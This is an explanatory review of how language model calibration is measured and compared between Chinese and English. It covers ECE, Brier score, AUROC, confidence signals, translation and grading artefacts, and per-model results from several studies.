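# Language model calibration in Chinese and English, and whether it transfers between them

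## What calibration is and what it would mean for it to transfer

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to an answer being correct. About 80% of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines the condition as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

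Calibration is a property of groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. However, nobody can tell from that model's confidence which answers to distrust.

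Calibration matters because people and software act on confidence. Many systems accept any answer above a confidence threshold without further checks and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. If a model is calibrated in English but overconfident in Chinese, the same threshold lets through more errors in Chinese, and users can't tell this from the output. Developers rarely publish calibration results for any language. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3, and found none. Most of the evidence on Chinese comes from multilingual studies that cover it as one of several languages, and few studies compare only Chinese and English.

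### Measuring the match

The usual measures of calibration need a confidence pᵢ and an outcome yᵢ for each answer i, where yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, called bins, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's size:

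ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N the total number of answers, accₖ the share of answers in the bin that are right, and confₖ their average confidence. The best possible ECE is zero. Researchers choose how to define the bins, and their choice affects the result. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Small differences between the ECE figures of different studies therefore mean little.

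ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Average confidence minus accuracy does, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 60% confidence and gets 70% right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the difference is zero, but each group is off by ten points, so the ECE is 0.10.

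The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The score is a "proper scoring rule", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that it combines calibration error with sharpness, which is roughly how far the confidences move from the average towards 0 and 1. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a Brier score well above zero.

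Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting ten points from every one leaves it unchanged.

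### One model, 100 questions, two languages

In this example, a model answers 100 questions in English and the same 100 in Chinese. Researchers use such matched questions, called parallel items, so that a difference in the questions is not mistaken for a difference between languages. In each language the model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. In English, 45 of the 90% answers and 30 of the 60% answers are right. In Chinese, 40 and 25 are right. The two right-hand columns of the table show the same Chinese answers with only the confidences changed.

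| | English | Chinese | Chinese, confidences changed to 80% and 50% | Chinese, 65% for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 75% | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.215 | 0.205 | 0.2275 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The Chinese ECE is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.10. The Brier score is (40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 25 × 0.4² + 25 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.215. The AUROC compares each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,000 pairs and ties in 1,025. Counting each tie as half gives (1,000 + 512.5) / 2,275, or 0.66.

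The model's confidence is the same in both languages, but its accuracy is ten points lower in Chinese, so it is calibrated in English and overconfident in Chinese. If a system accepted every answer given with 90% confidence, 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong in English and 20% in Chinese.

Psychologists know this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) attribute it to difficulty affecting accuracy more directly than confidence. They tested eleven models, in English only. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average but had a 9.6% chance of being right. For a model that is weaker in Chinese, switching from English to Chinese may have the same effect as making the questions harder. Models usually do lower their confidence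 in Chinese, but by too little. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the average accuracy of 25 models was 2.2 points lower in Chinese than in English, while their average confidence was only 1.0 point lower.

In the middle columns of the table, the Brier score rises by 0.050 from English to Chinese. Changing the Chinese confidences to 80% and 50%, which makes them perfectly calibrated, lowers the score by only 0.010. The other 0.040 comes from lower accuracy and weaker separation, so a worse Brier score in Chinese does not prove worse calibration. Brier scores from different tests are also not directly comparable. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that someone who guesses blindly on four-option questions and honestly reports 25% each time gets 0.1875, which is better than the Chinese score here.

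### Why a low ECE can mislead

If every Chinese answer is instead given a confidence of 65%, the model's overall accuracy, all the answers fall into one bin whose average confidence equals its accuracy, and ECE falls from 0.10 to 0. But the confidence is then useless for deciding which answers to check, and AUROC drops to 0.50. The Brier score also gets worse, because the original scores, though overconfident, helped distinguish the answers more likely to be correct from those less likely to be.

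Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated this case with 100,000 questions of random difficulty and ten answers to each. A constant guess of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. An estimator that used only the question's difficulty and ignored the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, so an estimator can do well on both measures even if its confidence doesn't depend on the particular answer. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier uncertainty, makes the related point that discarding all information about individual cases can bring ECE to zero with no loss of accuracy.

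If a model's confidences in Chinese all cluster around its average accuracy in that language, its ECE may be lower in Chinese than in English even though its confidence is worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. ECE should therefore be reported with AUROC, and preferably with accuracy as well.

### Four confidence signals

The formulas can use any number as the confidence. Studies of Chinese and English get this number from four signals, two of which require access to the model's internal scores.

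*Option probability* is the probability the model gives to the answer option it chose. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the logits of the option letters and convert them into probabilities that sum to one. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on this measure as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. The method works less well for free-text answers. Lin and colleagues observe that when a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording can have a low probability, so a low probability may reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than the fact. Calculating option probability also requires access to the logits, which many commercial services do not release.

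*P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "True". The method suits free text because the model chooses between the same two options however the answer is worded. It too requires the internal scores. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) took the highest score among the spellings of "True", subtracted the highest among those of "False", and put the difference x through 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so that equal scores gave 0.5. Their six languages include Chinese, but they kept the English words "True" and "False" even when the instruction was in Chinese.

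*Stated confidence* is a number, such as 80%, that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It requires only the model's text output, so it is the practical choice for closed commercial models. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, to write such numbers about its arithmetic. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 newer models, in English, for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. Models do not always use the whole scale. Nearly all the figures from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either near 25 or between 80 and 100. A stated number may also depend on how the request is phrased, in which case translating the request could change the number for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows.

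*Certainty words* are phrases such as "I think" or "definitely" that tell a reader how sure the speaker is. Studying them also requires no internal scores, and they appear in answers without the user asking for them. They don't correspond to fixed probabilities, so researchers have to count how often they appear in right and wrong answers or observe how readers respond to them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) did this for English with participants in the United States, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) added French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Hedging conventions differ between languages, so equal counts of "I think" and its Mandarin counterpart may not indicate equal confidence.

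Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite models whose token probabilities are well calibrated but whose stated confidence is not, and others for which the reverse is true. Testing the probabilities a model assigns to answer options in Chinese therefore doesn't show whether the percentages it gives users in chat are calibrated.

### Three senses of transfer

When researchers write that calibration does or does not transfer between languages, they may mean any of three things.

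In the simplest sense, calibration transfers if the model stays calibrated when the prompt language changes. Testing this means asking the same questions in Chinese and measuring calibration again, without fitting or adjusting anything. The model in the worked example fails this test.

Transfer can also mean that a correction fitted in one language works in another. The correction may be a threshold chosen on English answers, or temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number to make its probabilities less or more extreme. This kind of transfer is different from staying calibrated across languages. In the worked example, the English answers need no correction, so a correction fitted on them changes nothing and the Chinese answers remain ten points overconfident. If a model were instead ten points overconfident in both languages, with the same error in each at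 every level of confidence, it would be calibrated in neither, but a correction fitted on its English answers would fully correct its Chinese ones.

Transfer can also be tested on a model's internal signals. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. If a probe trained in one language also predicts correctness in another, the signal has transferred, regardless of what the model writes about its own certainty. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on French and applied it to English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, but they had no Chinese data. Discrimination declined fairly steadily as the languages grew less like French, whereas calibration changed irregularly. A probe can keep ranking answers well in a new language while its confidence estimates become less well calibrated, so anyone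 claiming transfer should specify which measure held up.

### Prompt language and country of origin

People often confuse comparing a single model across Chinese and English prompts with comparing models developed in China to models developed elsewhere. The second comparison can be made entirely in one language.

Michael and colleagues' results allow a comparison by origin, because they put their English questions to two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as well as to American ones. On the life-expectancy test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.031, within the range of 0.025 to 0.063 for the American reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model without that reasoning step, had an ECE of 0.124, so the two DeepSeek models differed more from each other than DeepSeek-R1 did from any of the American reasoning models. These figures don't measure calibration in Chinese. *Beyond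 the Final Layer* (2025) allows a comparison by origin in Chinese, with results for Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek alongside Mistral, from France, and Phi, from Microsoft.

A model can be better calibrated in Chinese than another model even if its calibration worsens more from English to Chinese. Suppose a Chinese-developed model has an ECE of 0.12 in both languages, and an American one has 0.04 in English and 0.10 in Chinese. The American model is better calibrated in Chinese, but its ECE rises by 0.06 from English to Chinese, while the Chinese-developed model's stays the same. To find out whether calibration transfers better in models developed in China, researchers have to measure the change from English to Chinese in each model and then compare the changes. A model's origin can also be unclear. Of the 25 models that Du and colleagues tested, eight start from Qwen3.8, a base model by the Chinese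 company Alibaba, and 13 from Google's Gemma 4. At least one developer fine-tuned models from both.

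## How the test itself changes the measured gap

Most Chinese questions in multilingual studies are translated from English. The model answers them, a person or a program marks the answers, and the researcher compares the marks with the model's confidence. An error at any of these steps, including the translation, can make a model look worse calibrated in Chinese than it is, or hide a real difference between the languages.

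Translation errors can make a model look overconfident in Chinese when it isn't. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time in both languages and gives every answer 75% confidence. Mistranslation then leaves 10 of every 100 Chinese questions with an answer key that no longer fits. The model is still 75% confident on those ten but never picks the keyed answer. It gets 75% of the other 90 right, so its measured accuracy in Chinese falls to 67.5% and it looks 7.5 points overconfident. Graders who reject correct Chinese answers also make the model look overconfident, while those who accept wrong answers hide overconfidence.

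### Errors in the source and in the translation

English benchmarks contain mistakes too. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined five English tests and their machine translations into European languages, but had no Chinese data. One English science question said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version kept the mistake. A mistake that is carried over in translation affects both versions, so it need not create a gap between them.

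Translation errors affect only the translated version of a test. In one French item, "Wrong" in the moral sense became "Faux", which means false. In a Slovenian maths problem, a change of units made the calculation invalid. Thellmann and colleagues estimated that such errors are associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points, after controlling for errors in the source and for whether the model solved the English original. They did not measure confidence, and calibration gets worse only if confidence does not fall with accuracy. Removing the estimated effect changed the models' scores more than their ranking, so translation errors are a bigger problem for comparisons between languages than for comparisons between models.

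Many of the Chinese results in this field come from MMMLU, OpenAI's multilingual release of MMLU. Professional translators produced it from MMLU's large set of English multiple-choice exam questions. Yeom and colleagues audited 24 MMMLU items in each of six languages. They found major defects in 2 of the 24 English items, both with doubtful answer keys, and in up to 10 of 24 in Chinese and Hindi, an upper figure that covers the two languages together. Most of the defects were mistranslated or corrupted answer options, such as fractions that had turned into dates. With only 24 items, a count of 10 is compatible with a true defect rate from about a quarter to three-fifths.

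MMMLU has no shared item numbers, so researchers match the versions of a question by their row in the file. Some rows don't line up, and a team that keeps them compares different questions in the two languages. Yeom and colleagues dropped 238 of 14,042 rows because the versions were misaligned or had different answer letters, and Du and colleagues removed 237 misaligned MMLU items from their own test.

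Professional translation therefore does not guarantee quality, and machine translation is not always worse. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had Hindi speakers compare three versions of 50 MMMLU items without knowing which was which. A fresh translation by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 45% of their votes and the model's edit of the MMMLU text won 38%, leaving 17% for the unedited MMMLU text. The paper did not repeat this comparison in Chinese, but *PISA-Bench* (2025), a test for models that read both images and text, includes a small check of Chinese translations. Native speakers reviewed 50 items translated by GPT-4. They judged 86% of the Chinese ones free of errors and found no major mistakes in the rest.

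The translation method can also change the measured gap. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) links systematic errors in existing translations of MMLU to translating the question and its answer options separately. In languages with grammatical gender, word endings can then give away the right answer and make the translated item easier than the original. Chinese has no grammatical gender, but translating an ambiguous option without seeing the question can still give it the wrong meaning.

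### The same items, translated by people and by a language model

Du and colleagues tested how much the translator matters. They used items from Belebele, a reading comprehension test, and XNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their 25 models, which return a probability for each answer option, answered the same items in English, in the benchmark's own human translation, and in a new translation by GPT-6 Astra, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. The models scored higher on the LLM translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

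In Chinese, with 100 items per benchmark, the results were as follows. In the overconfidence rows, a negative figure means underconfidence.

| | English | Chinese, human translation | Chinese, LLM translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele accuracy | 98.8% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Belebele overconfidence | not given | −1.4 points | −1.2 points |
| XNLI accuracy | 91.2% | 81.5% | 87.1% |
| XNLI overconfidence | not given | +3.2 points | +1.9 points |

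On XNLI, changing the translation reduces the measured loss of accuracy in Chinese from 9.7 points to 4.1, and also reduces overconfidence. The 5.6-point difference in accuracy has a 95% interval of 0.04 to 11.6, which barely excludes zero. On Belebele the difference is 0.4 points and could be chance. The effect is therefore weaker in Chinese than in Tamil or Hindi, where the LLM translation raised Belebele accuracy by 9.0 and 7.4 points.

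Du and colleagues conclude that LLM-translated tests understate the gap between English and other languages. They suggest that an LLM's translation stays close to the English source, which makes it easier for models than text that a person wrote or translated. If so, a model could do well on such a test and still struggle with ordinary Chinese.

But the human translations might contain more errors, as MMMLU's apparently do. If so, the human-translated items overstate the gap and the LLM-translated ones give a more accurate estimate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because no native speaker reviewed the LLM translations and the team did not recheck whether each XNLI label still held after translation. To find out, bilingual reviewers would have to check both versions and compare accuracy only on items where both are faithful to the English.

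The uncertainty affects the main result for Chinese, a 2.2-point loss of accuracy that Du and colleagues report across all their parallel items. The loss was 3.2 points on the human-translated items alone, although the two sets also contain different mixes of tasks.

### The languages of the question, the answer and the self-check

When a researcher asks a model whether its own answer is correct, the question, the answer, and the instruction to check the answer can each be in a different language. A test "in Chinese" usually switches all three at once. Yeom and colleagues switched them separately in their October 2026 study.

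The study tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, using three benchmarks of 960 questions each. The benchmarks were MMMLU, the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and LSQA, a new set of questions about the history, geography, society and celebrities associated with each language. LSQA follows the design of an earlier benchmark, MlingConf. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and published weights. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba, and the rest came from Meta, Google, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere.

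Each model received every question in six languages, and the prompts requested an answer to each version in each of the six, giving 36 answers per question. The model then checked each answer six times, with the instruction in a different language each time. This produced 1,036,800 answers and 6,220,800 self-checks. Because the answer and its accuracy stayed the same across the six checks, any change in calibration had to come from the instruction.

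The confidence signal was P(True), calculated as

P(True) = σ(max ℓₜ − max ℓ_f), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here ℓₜ and ℓ_f are the logits of the spellings of "True" and "False", capitalized or not, and with or without a leading space. If the highest "True" logit is 2 above the highest "False" logit, P(True) is σ(2), or about 0.88.

The language of the instruction changed ECE by up to 0.04, averaged over the other settings. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three benchmarks, and Korean or Chinese ones gave the highest. AUROC changed by at most 0.02. The average ECE on each benchmark was between 0.27 and 0.37, so the models were badly calibrated whatever the language. A difference of 0.04 is modest by comparison, but it is large enough to matter when comparing two languages. A researcher who translated only the self-check could report worse calibration in Chinese even though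 the answers were the same. ECE also doesn't show whether Chinese instructions made the models overconfident or underconfident.

The P(True) of individual answers could change far more. One model correctly answered in French that the Great Fire of London lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. Its P(True) for that answer was 1.00 with an English or French instruction, 0.03 with a Japanese one, and 0.0001 with a Chinese one. Yeom and colleagues chose this case because it had the widest spread among 109 reviewed answers, so it is not typical. In another of their examples, the Chinese instruction helped, giving a wrong answer about embryos a P(True) of 0.68, compared with at least 0.99 with the English one.

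The words "True" and "False" stayed in English, so models given Chinese instructions had to reply in a different language. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect. They kept the English words because in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one of the two translations usually spans several tokens, so the first token would capture only part of a word. The most direct Chinese translations are single tokens in nine of the ten models' vocabularies, as long as no space comes before them. Anyone comparing only Chinese and English could therefore repeat most of the experiment with Chinese words and see how much of the effect remains.

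On LSQA and TriviaQA, AUROC was about 0.02 to 0.03 higher when the requested answer language matched that of the question or the self-check, but ECE did not improve. The two gains are not additive. On LSQA, the fitted effects imply that AUROC rises by 0.024 when only the question and answer languages match, and by 0.026 when the self-check language matches too. Checking a Chinese answer to a Chinese question with an English instruction should therefore barely reduce discrimination, although it may change ECE. These estimates pool all six languages, so they are not specific to Chinese and English.

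Models also often answer in a language other than the one requested. Reviewers checked 162 answers per requested language. When the prompt requested Chinese, 76.5% of answers were in Chinese and 13.6% were in another language. When it requested English, 34.0% were in English and 38.3% were in another language. The remaining answers mixed languages, were too short to classify or were empty. A study that groups answers by requested language may therefore be comparing answers that are often in the same language. On TriviaQA, among answers requested in English, the advantage of English questions fell from 21.3 to 15.2 points when only answers actually written in English were kept.

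Such choices can also change which model looks best calibrated. When Yeom and colleagues switched only the self-check from English to five other languages, six of the 45 model pairs swapped order on ECE. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B fell from second place to ninth. These ranks average over all five languages, so they don't show the effect of switching to Chinese alone. Still, a claim that models from China are better or worse calibrated than others could depend on the language of the self-check.

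Even a setting unrelated to language can have a larger effect. Qwen3-8B has a "thinking" mode, in which it normally writes out its reasoning before answering. Yeom and colleagues used this mode's prompt format for the self-check on LSQA, with English instructions, but took the score before the model wrote any reasoning. ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.143, an apparent improvement, but AUROC also fell, from 0.862 to 0.572, and the median P(True) dropped from 1.000 to 0.516 as the model became unsure of nearly every answer. A team that used this format in only one of its two languages would mistake the format's effect for a difference between the languages.

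### Marking the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because a program can compare the chosen letter with the key. For free-text answers, researchers often use another language model as a judge. Yeom and colleagues used M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge that scores each answer from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as correct. They compared its scores with those of human reviewers.

On LSQA, the judge and the reviewers accepted the same share of answers requested in English. For answers requested in Chinese, the judge's share was 11.3 percentage points lower than the reviewers'. Marking does not affect the model's confidence, so this error by itself would add 11.3 points to the model's apparent overconfidence in Chinese and nothing in English. The Chinese figure comes from about 50 answers, give or take roughly ten points, so the true bias could be small or twice as large. For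 Japanese, the judge's share was 1.9 points lower.

The judge's errors also varied by model. M-Prometheus-14B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, yet it scored Qwen2.5-14B's free-text answers 20 points too low, a larger underestimate than for any other model. Using this judge would make Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese-developed model, look much more overconfident than it is.

On MMMLU the judge was instead too lenient. It marked 66.0% of the sampled answers correct, against 37.9% for the reviewers, and sometimes accepted the wrong option. Over the full set, the judge put the models' average accuracy at 65.8%, while matching the chosen letter to the key gave 52.3%. Using the judge's marks would have lowered the models' average measured overconfidence by 13.5 points. It would also have shrunk the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8, though the same judge can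 create a language gap on another test.

Judges are also less reliable when they read Chinese. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) gave four models 419 instructions with two candidate answers each and asked which answer was better. Showing the same material in Chinese instead of English changed 11.1% to 14.4% of their decisions, and all four were less accurate in Chinese. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 72.8%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only Chinese-developed judge, was the most accurate in both languages, but its accuracy still fell from 90.5% to 87.8%.

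A preference for English doesn't explain this. When Yin showed the judges a good answer beside its Chinese translation, they called it a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. General instability in the judges' decisions explains part of it. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Claude Haiku 4.5's decision on 13.6% of the English items, while switching to Chinese changed it on 14.2%. Translation may also contribute. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the items with an instruction to preserve every mistake, but Yin checked the results only automatically. If a translation accidentally corrected the worse answer, the judge would have been right to change its decision.

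### Questions written in Chinese

Using questions originally written in Chinese avoids translation errors. Du and colleagues include such native sets in their overall scores, among them CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions. Native questions also use natural wording and can cover Chinese history, law and everyday life, which tests made for English speakers largely leave out.

A native Chinese question has no English counterpart. If a model is more overconfident on CMMLU than on an English exam, the hard-easy effect could explain the difference, because the Chinese exam may be harder. Du and colleagues therefore leave the native sets out of their comparison between languages.

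Translating native Chinese questions into English lets the same questions be compared in both languages, but it changes what the comparison measures. Yeom and colleagues found that accuracy on LSQA's Chinese-related questions was 10.2 points higher when models read and answered them in Chinese, after allowing for how well the models did in each language generally. The 95% interval ran from 7.2 to 13.2 points, and all ten models showed the effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 generated the questions and Yeom and colleagues checked them, so they may differ from questions Chinese speakers would write unprompted. But the result suggests that a test made only of questions translated from English misses an advantage models have in Chinese, and that one made only of questions translated from Chinese would favour Chinese.

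Adapting each question to its new culture doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested the safety of two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, but did not measure calibration. The paper notes that literal translation leaves oddities such as English names in foreign-language prompts, and that rewriting every prompt from scratch still wouldn't guarantee equivalent versions.

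To find out whether a model's calibration changes with the language, researchers need the same questions in both languages. Ideally, some would be translated from English and others from Chinese, with results reported separately for each direction. Researchers who want to know how far a user in China can trust the model's confidence need questions originally written in Chinese, like the ones that user would ask, and don't need English versions.

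### What a two-language test should report

Researchers who run a test of this kind should report where the questions came from, who translated them, and how many defects bilingual reviewers found in each language. They should also report the results without the defective items. If the gap shrinks, translation errors caused part of it. Automated error detection is not yet a good substitute for those reviewers. Thellmann and colleagues measured how closely five systems matched professional translators in marking errors. The best scored only 0.55, where 1 would be complete agreement, and they tested only European languages.

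Yeom and colleagues recommend reporting the languages of the question, the requested answer, the model's actual answer and the self-check. Researchers comparing Chinese and English should also report which words they scored as "True" and "False" and whether the prompt format was the same in both languages. The most informative design includes mixed cases, such as a Chinese answer with an English self-check, because comparing all-English with all-Chinese can't show which change caused the difference.

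If an automated judge marks the answers, researchers should compare it with human reviewers separately in each language, using a large enough sample. With about 50 answers, Yeom and colleagues had a margin of error of ten points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to three points would take roughly 550 answers per language. A second reviewer should mark some of the same answers, since people also disagree about what counts as correct.

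The results should include an interval for the difference between the two languages' scores, as well as the scores themselves. Du and colleagues calculate such intervals by repeatedly sampling questions at random and keeping every language version of each one. This prevents a few unusually hard questions from counting in one language and not in the other.

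## Answer-option probabilities in Chinese and English

Multiple-choice questions give the most direct reading of a model's confidence. The prompt lists options A to D and stops where the answer should go. The researcher then converts the logits of the four letters into option probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If the logits of A, B, C and D are 2, 4, 1 and 1, then

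P(B) = e⁴ / (e² + e⁴ + e¹ + e¹) = 0.81

The model's answer is B and its confidence is 0.81. Confidence measured this way can't fall below 0.25, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to one is at least a quarter.

The result changes if the total covers the model's whole vocabulary instead of the four letters. Suppose B is correct, but a Chinese prompt leads the model to give a logit of 5 to the first token of a phrase like "The answer is". B's probability drops to 0.25, and that token ranks first at 0.69. A program that takes the top-ranked token as the answer will mark the model wrong, although B ranks above the other three options. Du and colleagues avoided this problem with their untuned models by applying the softmax to the option keys alone.

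### Six models in two languages

*Beyond the Final Layer*, by Ej Zhou, Caiqi Zhang and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, reports Chinese and English results model by model. The team tested eight model families on MMMLU, the professionally translated exam whose Chinese version has the defects described above. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 7 to 14 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than today's leading systems. The team drew 1,000 questions at random for each of 15 languages, so the Chinese and English questions may not be the same. Each question came after eight solved examples in the same language. The team calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins.

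Each cell in the table gives the English figure, then the Chinese one. The last column is the Brier score minus a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy. Subtracting this removes most of the effect of accuracy on the Brier score. The model would score a(1 − a) if it gave every answer the same confidence, a, so a positive figure means that its actual confidence did worse than that.

| Model (developer) | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score minus constant guess |
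|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 (Meta) | 61.2% → 23.1% | 0.046 → 0.419 | 0.804 → 0.506 | 0.176 → 0.196 | −0.061 → +0.018 |
| Aya (Cohere) | 57.4% → 52.2% | 0.207 → 0.171 | 0.747 → 0.674 | 0.253 → 0.288 | +0.008 → +0.038 |
| Mistral (Mistral) | 54.0% → 16.7% | 0.239 → 0.336 | 0.738 → 0.621 | 0.280 → 0.246 | +0.031 → +0.107 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 73.1% → 44.6% | 0.205 → 0.320 | 0.711 → 0.597 | 0.179 → 0.262 | −0.017 → +0.015 |
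| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 65.6% → 47.0% | 0.158 → 0.125 | 0.782 → 0.853 | 0.193 → 0.174 | −0.033 → −0.075 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 47.1% → 43.1% | 0.091 → 0.161 | 0.662 → 0.690 | 0.229 → 0.240 | −0.020 → −0.006 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | not given | 0.121 → not given | 0.823 → not given | not given | not given |
| Olmo3 (Allen Institute for AI) | not given | 0.287 → not given | 0.647 → not given | not given | not given |

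All eight models had a higher AUROC in English than on average across the 14 other languages, and all but Olmo3 had a lower ECE. Of the six models with Chinese results, four had a higher ECE in Chinese than in English, while Aya and Qwen2.5 had a lower one.

Three of these differences in ECE could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues give 95% intervals for English ECE of 0.172 to 0.246 for Aya, 0.127 to 0.191 for Qwen2.5, and 0.050 to 0.162 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's Chinese ECE of 0.161 is just inside its English interval. The Chinese figures for Aya (0.171) and Qwen2.5 (0.125) are just below their English intervals, but they also have sampling error.

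Aya has a lower ECE in Chinese than in English, but its confidence is no more useful there. The model is overconfident overall, averaging 76.9% confidence and just under 50% accuracy across the MMMLU languages. Its AUROC falls from 0.747 in English to 0.674 in Chinese, well below the English interval of 0.716 to 0.777. Its Brier score is worse than that of a constant guess in both languages, and by more in Chinese. By that measure, five of the six models do worse in Chinese than in English, and Qwen2.5 does better.

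### The LLaMA3 result in Chinese

LLaMA3 has by far the largest rise in ECE, but its Chinese accuracy is inconsistent with the much higher scores in other Chinese tests of the same model. It scored 23.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured 42.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on a machine-translated Mandarin version of MMLU. The model's English score in that study, 59.4%, is close to the 61.2% in the table. On CMMLU, the set of Chinese exam questions, *How Well Do LLMs Handle Cantonese?* (2024) reports scores between 44% and 63% for the model, depending on the subject group and the prompt.

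The ECE and the Brier score also conflict. The Brier score consists mainly of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, plus the variance of the outcomes within the bin:

Brier ≈ Σₖ (nₖ / N) × [(accₖ − confₖ)² + accₖ(1 − accₖ)]

The approximation ignores differences in confidence within a bin. The average squared gap is at least ECE², because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. For LLaMA3 in Chinese, ECE² is 0.4194², or 0.176. The reported Brier score is 0.196, which leaves at most 0.020 for the variance of the outcomes.

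A model that is right 23.1% of the time has an outcome variance of 0.231 × 0.769 = 0.178. Binning the answers reduces this variance only to the extent that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and with an AUROC of 0.506, it barely does. The Brier score should therefore be about 0.176 + 0.178 = 0.354, nearly twice the reported figure.

Of the two, the ECE is more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues also report that LLaMA3's average confidence in Chinese was 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones. A right answer with 22.2% confidence misses its outcome by 77.8 points, and a wrong one with 23.6% confidence misses by 23.6 points. The average miss is

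0.231 × 0.778 + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.361

Grouping answers into bins can cancel errors in opposite directions but can't increase the total error. The ECE therefore can't exceed 0.361, yet the reported value is 0.419. The reported Brier score is consistent with the same averages, which imply a score of at least 0.183.

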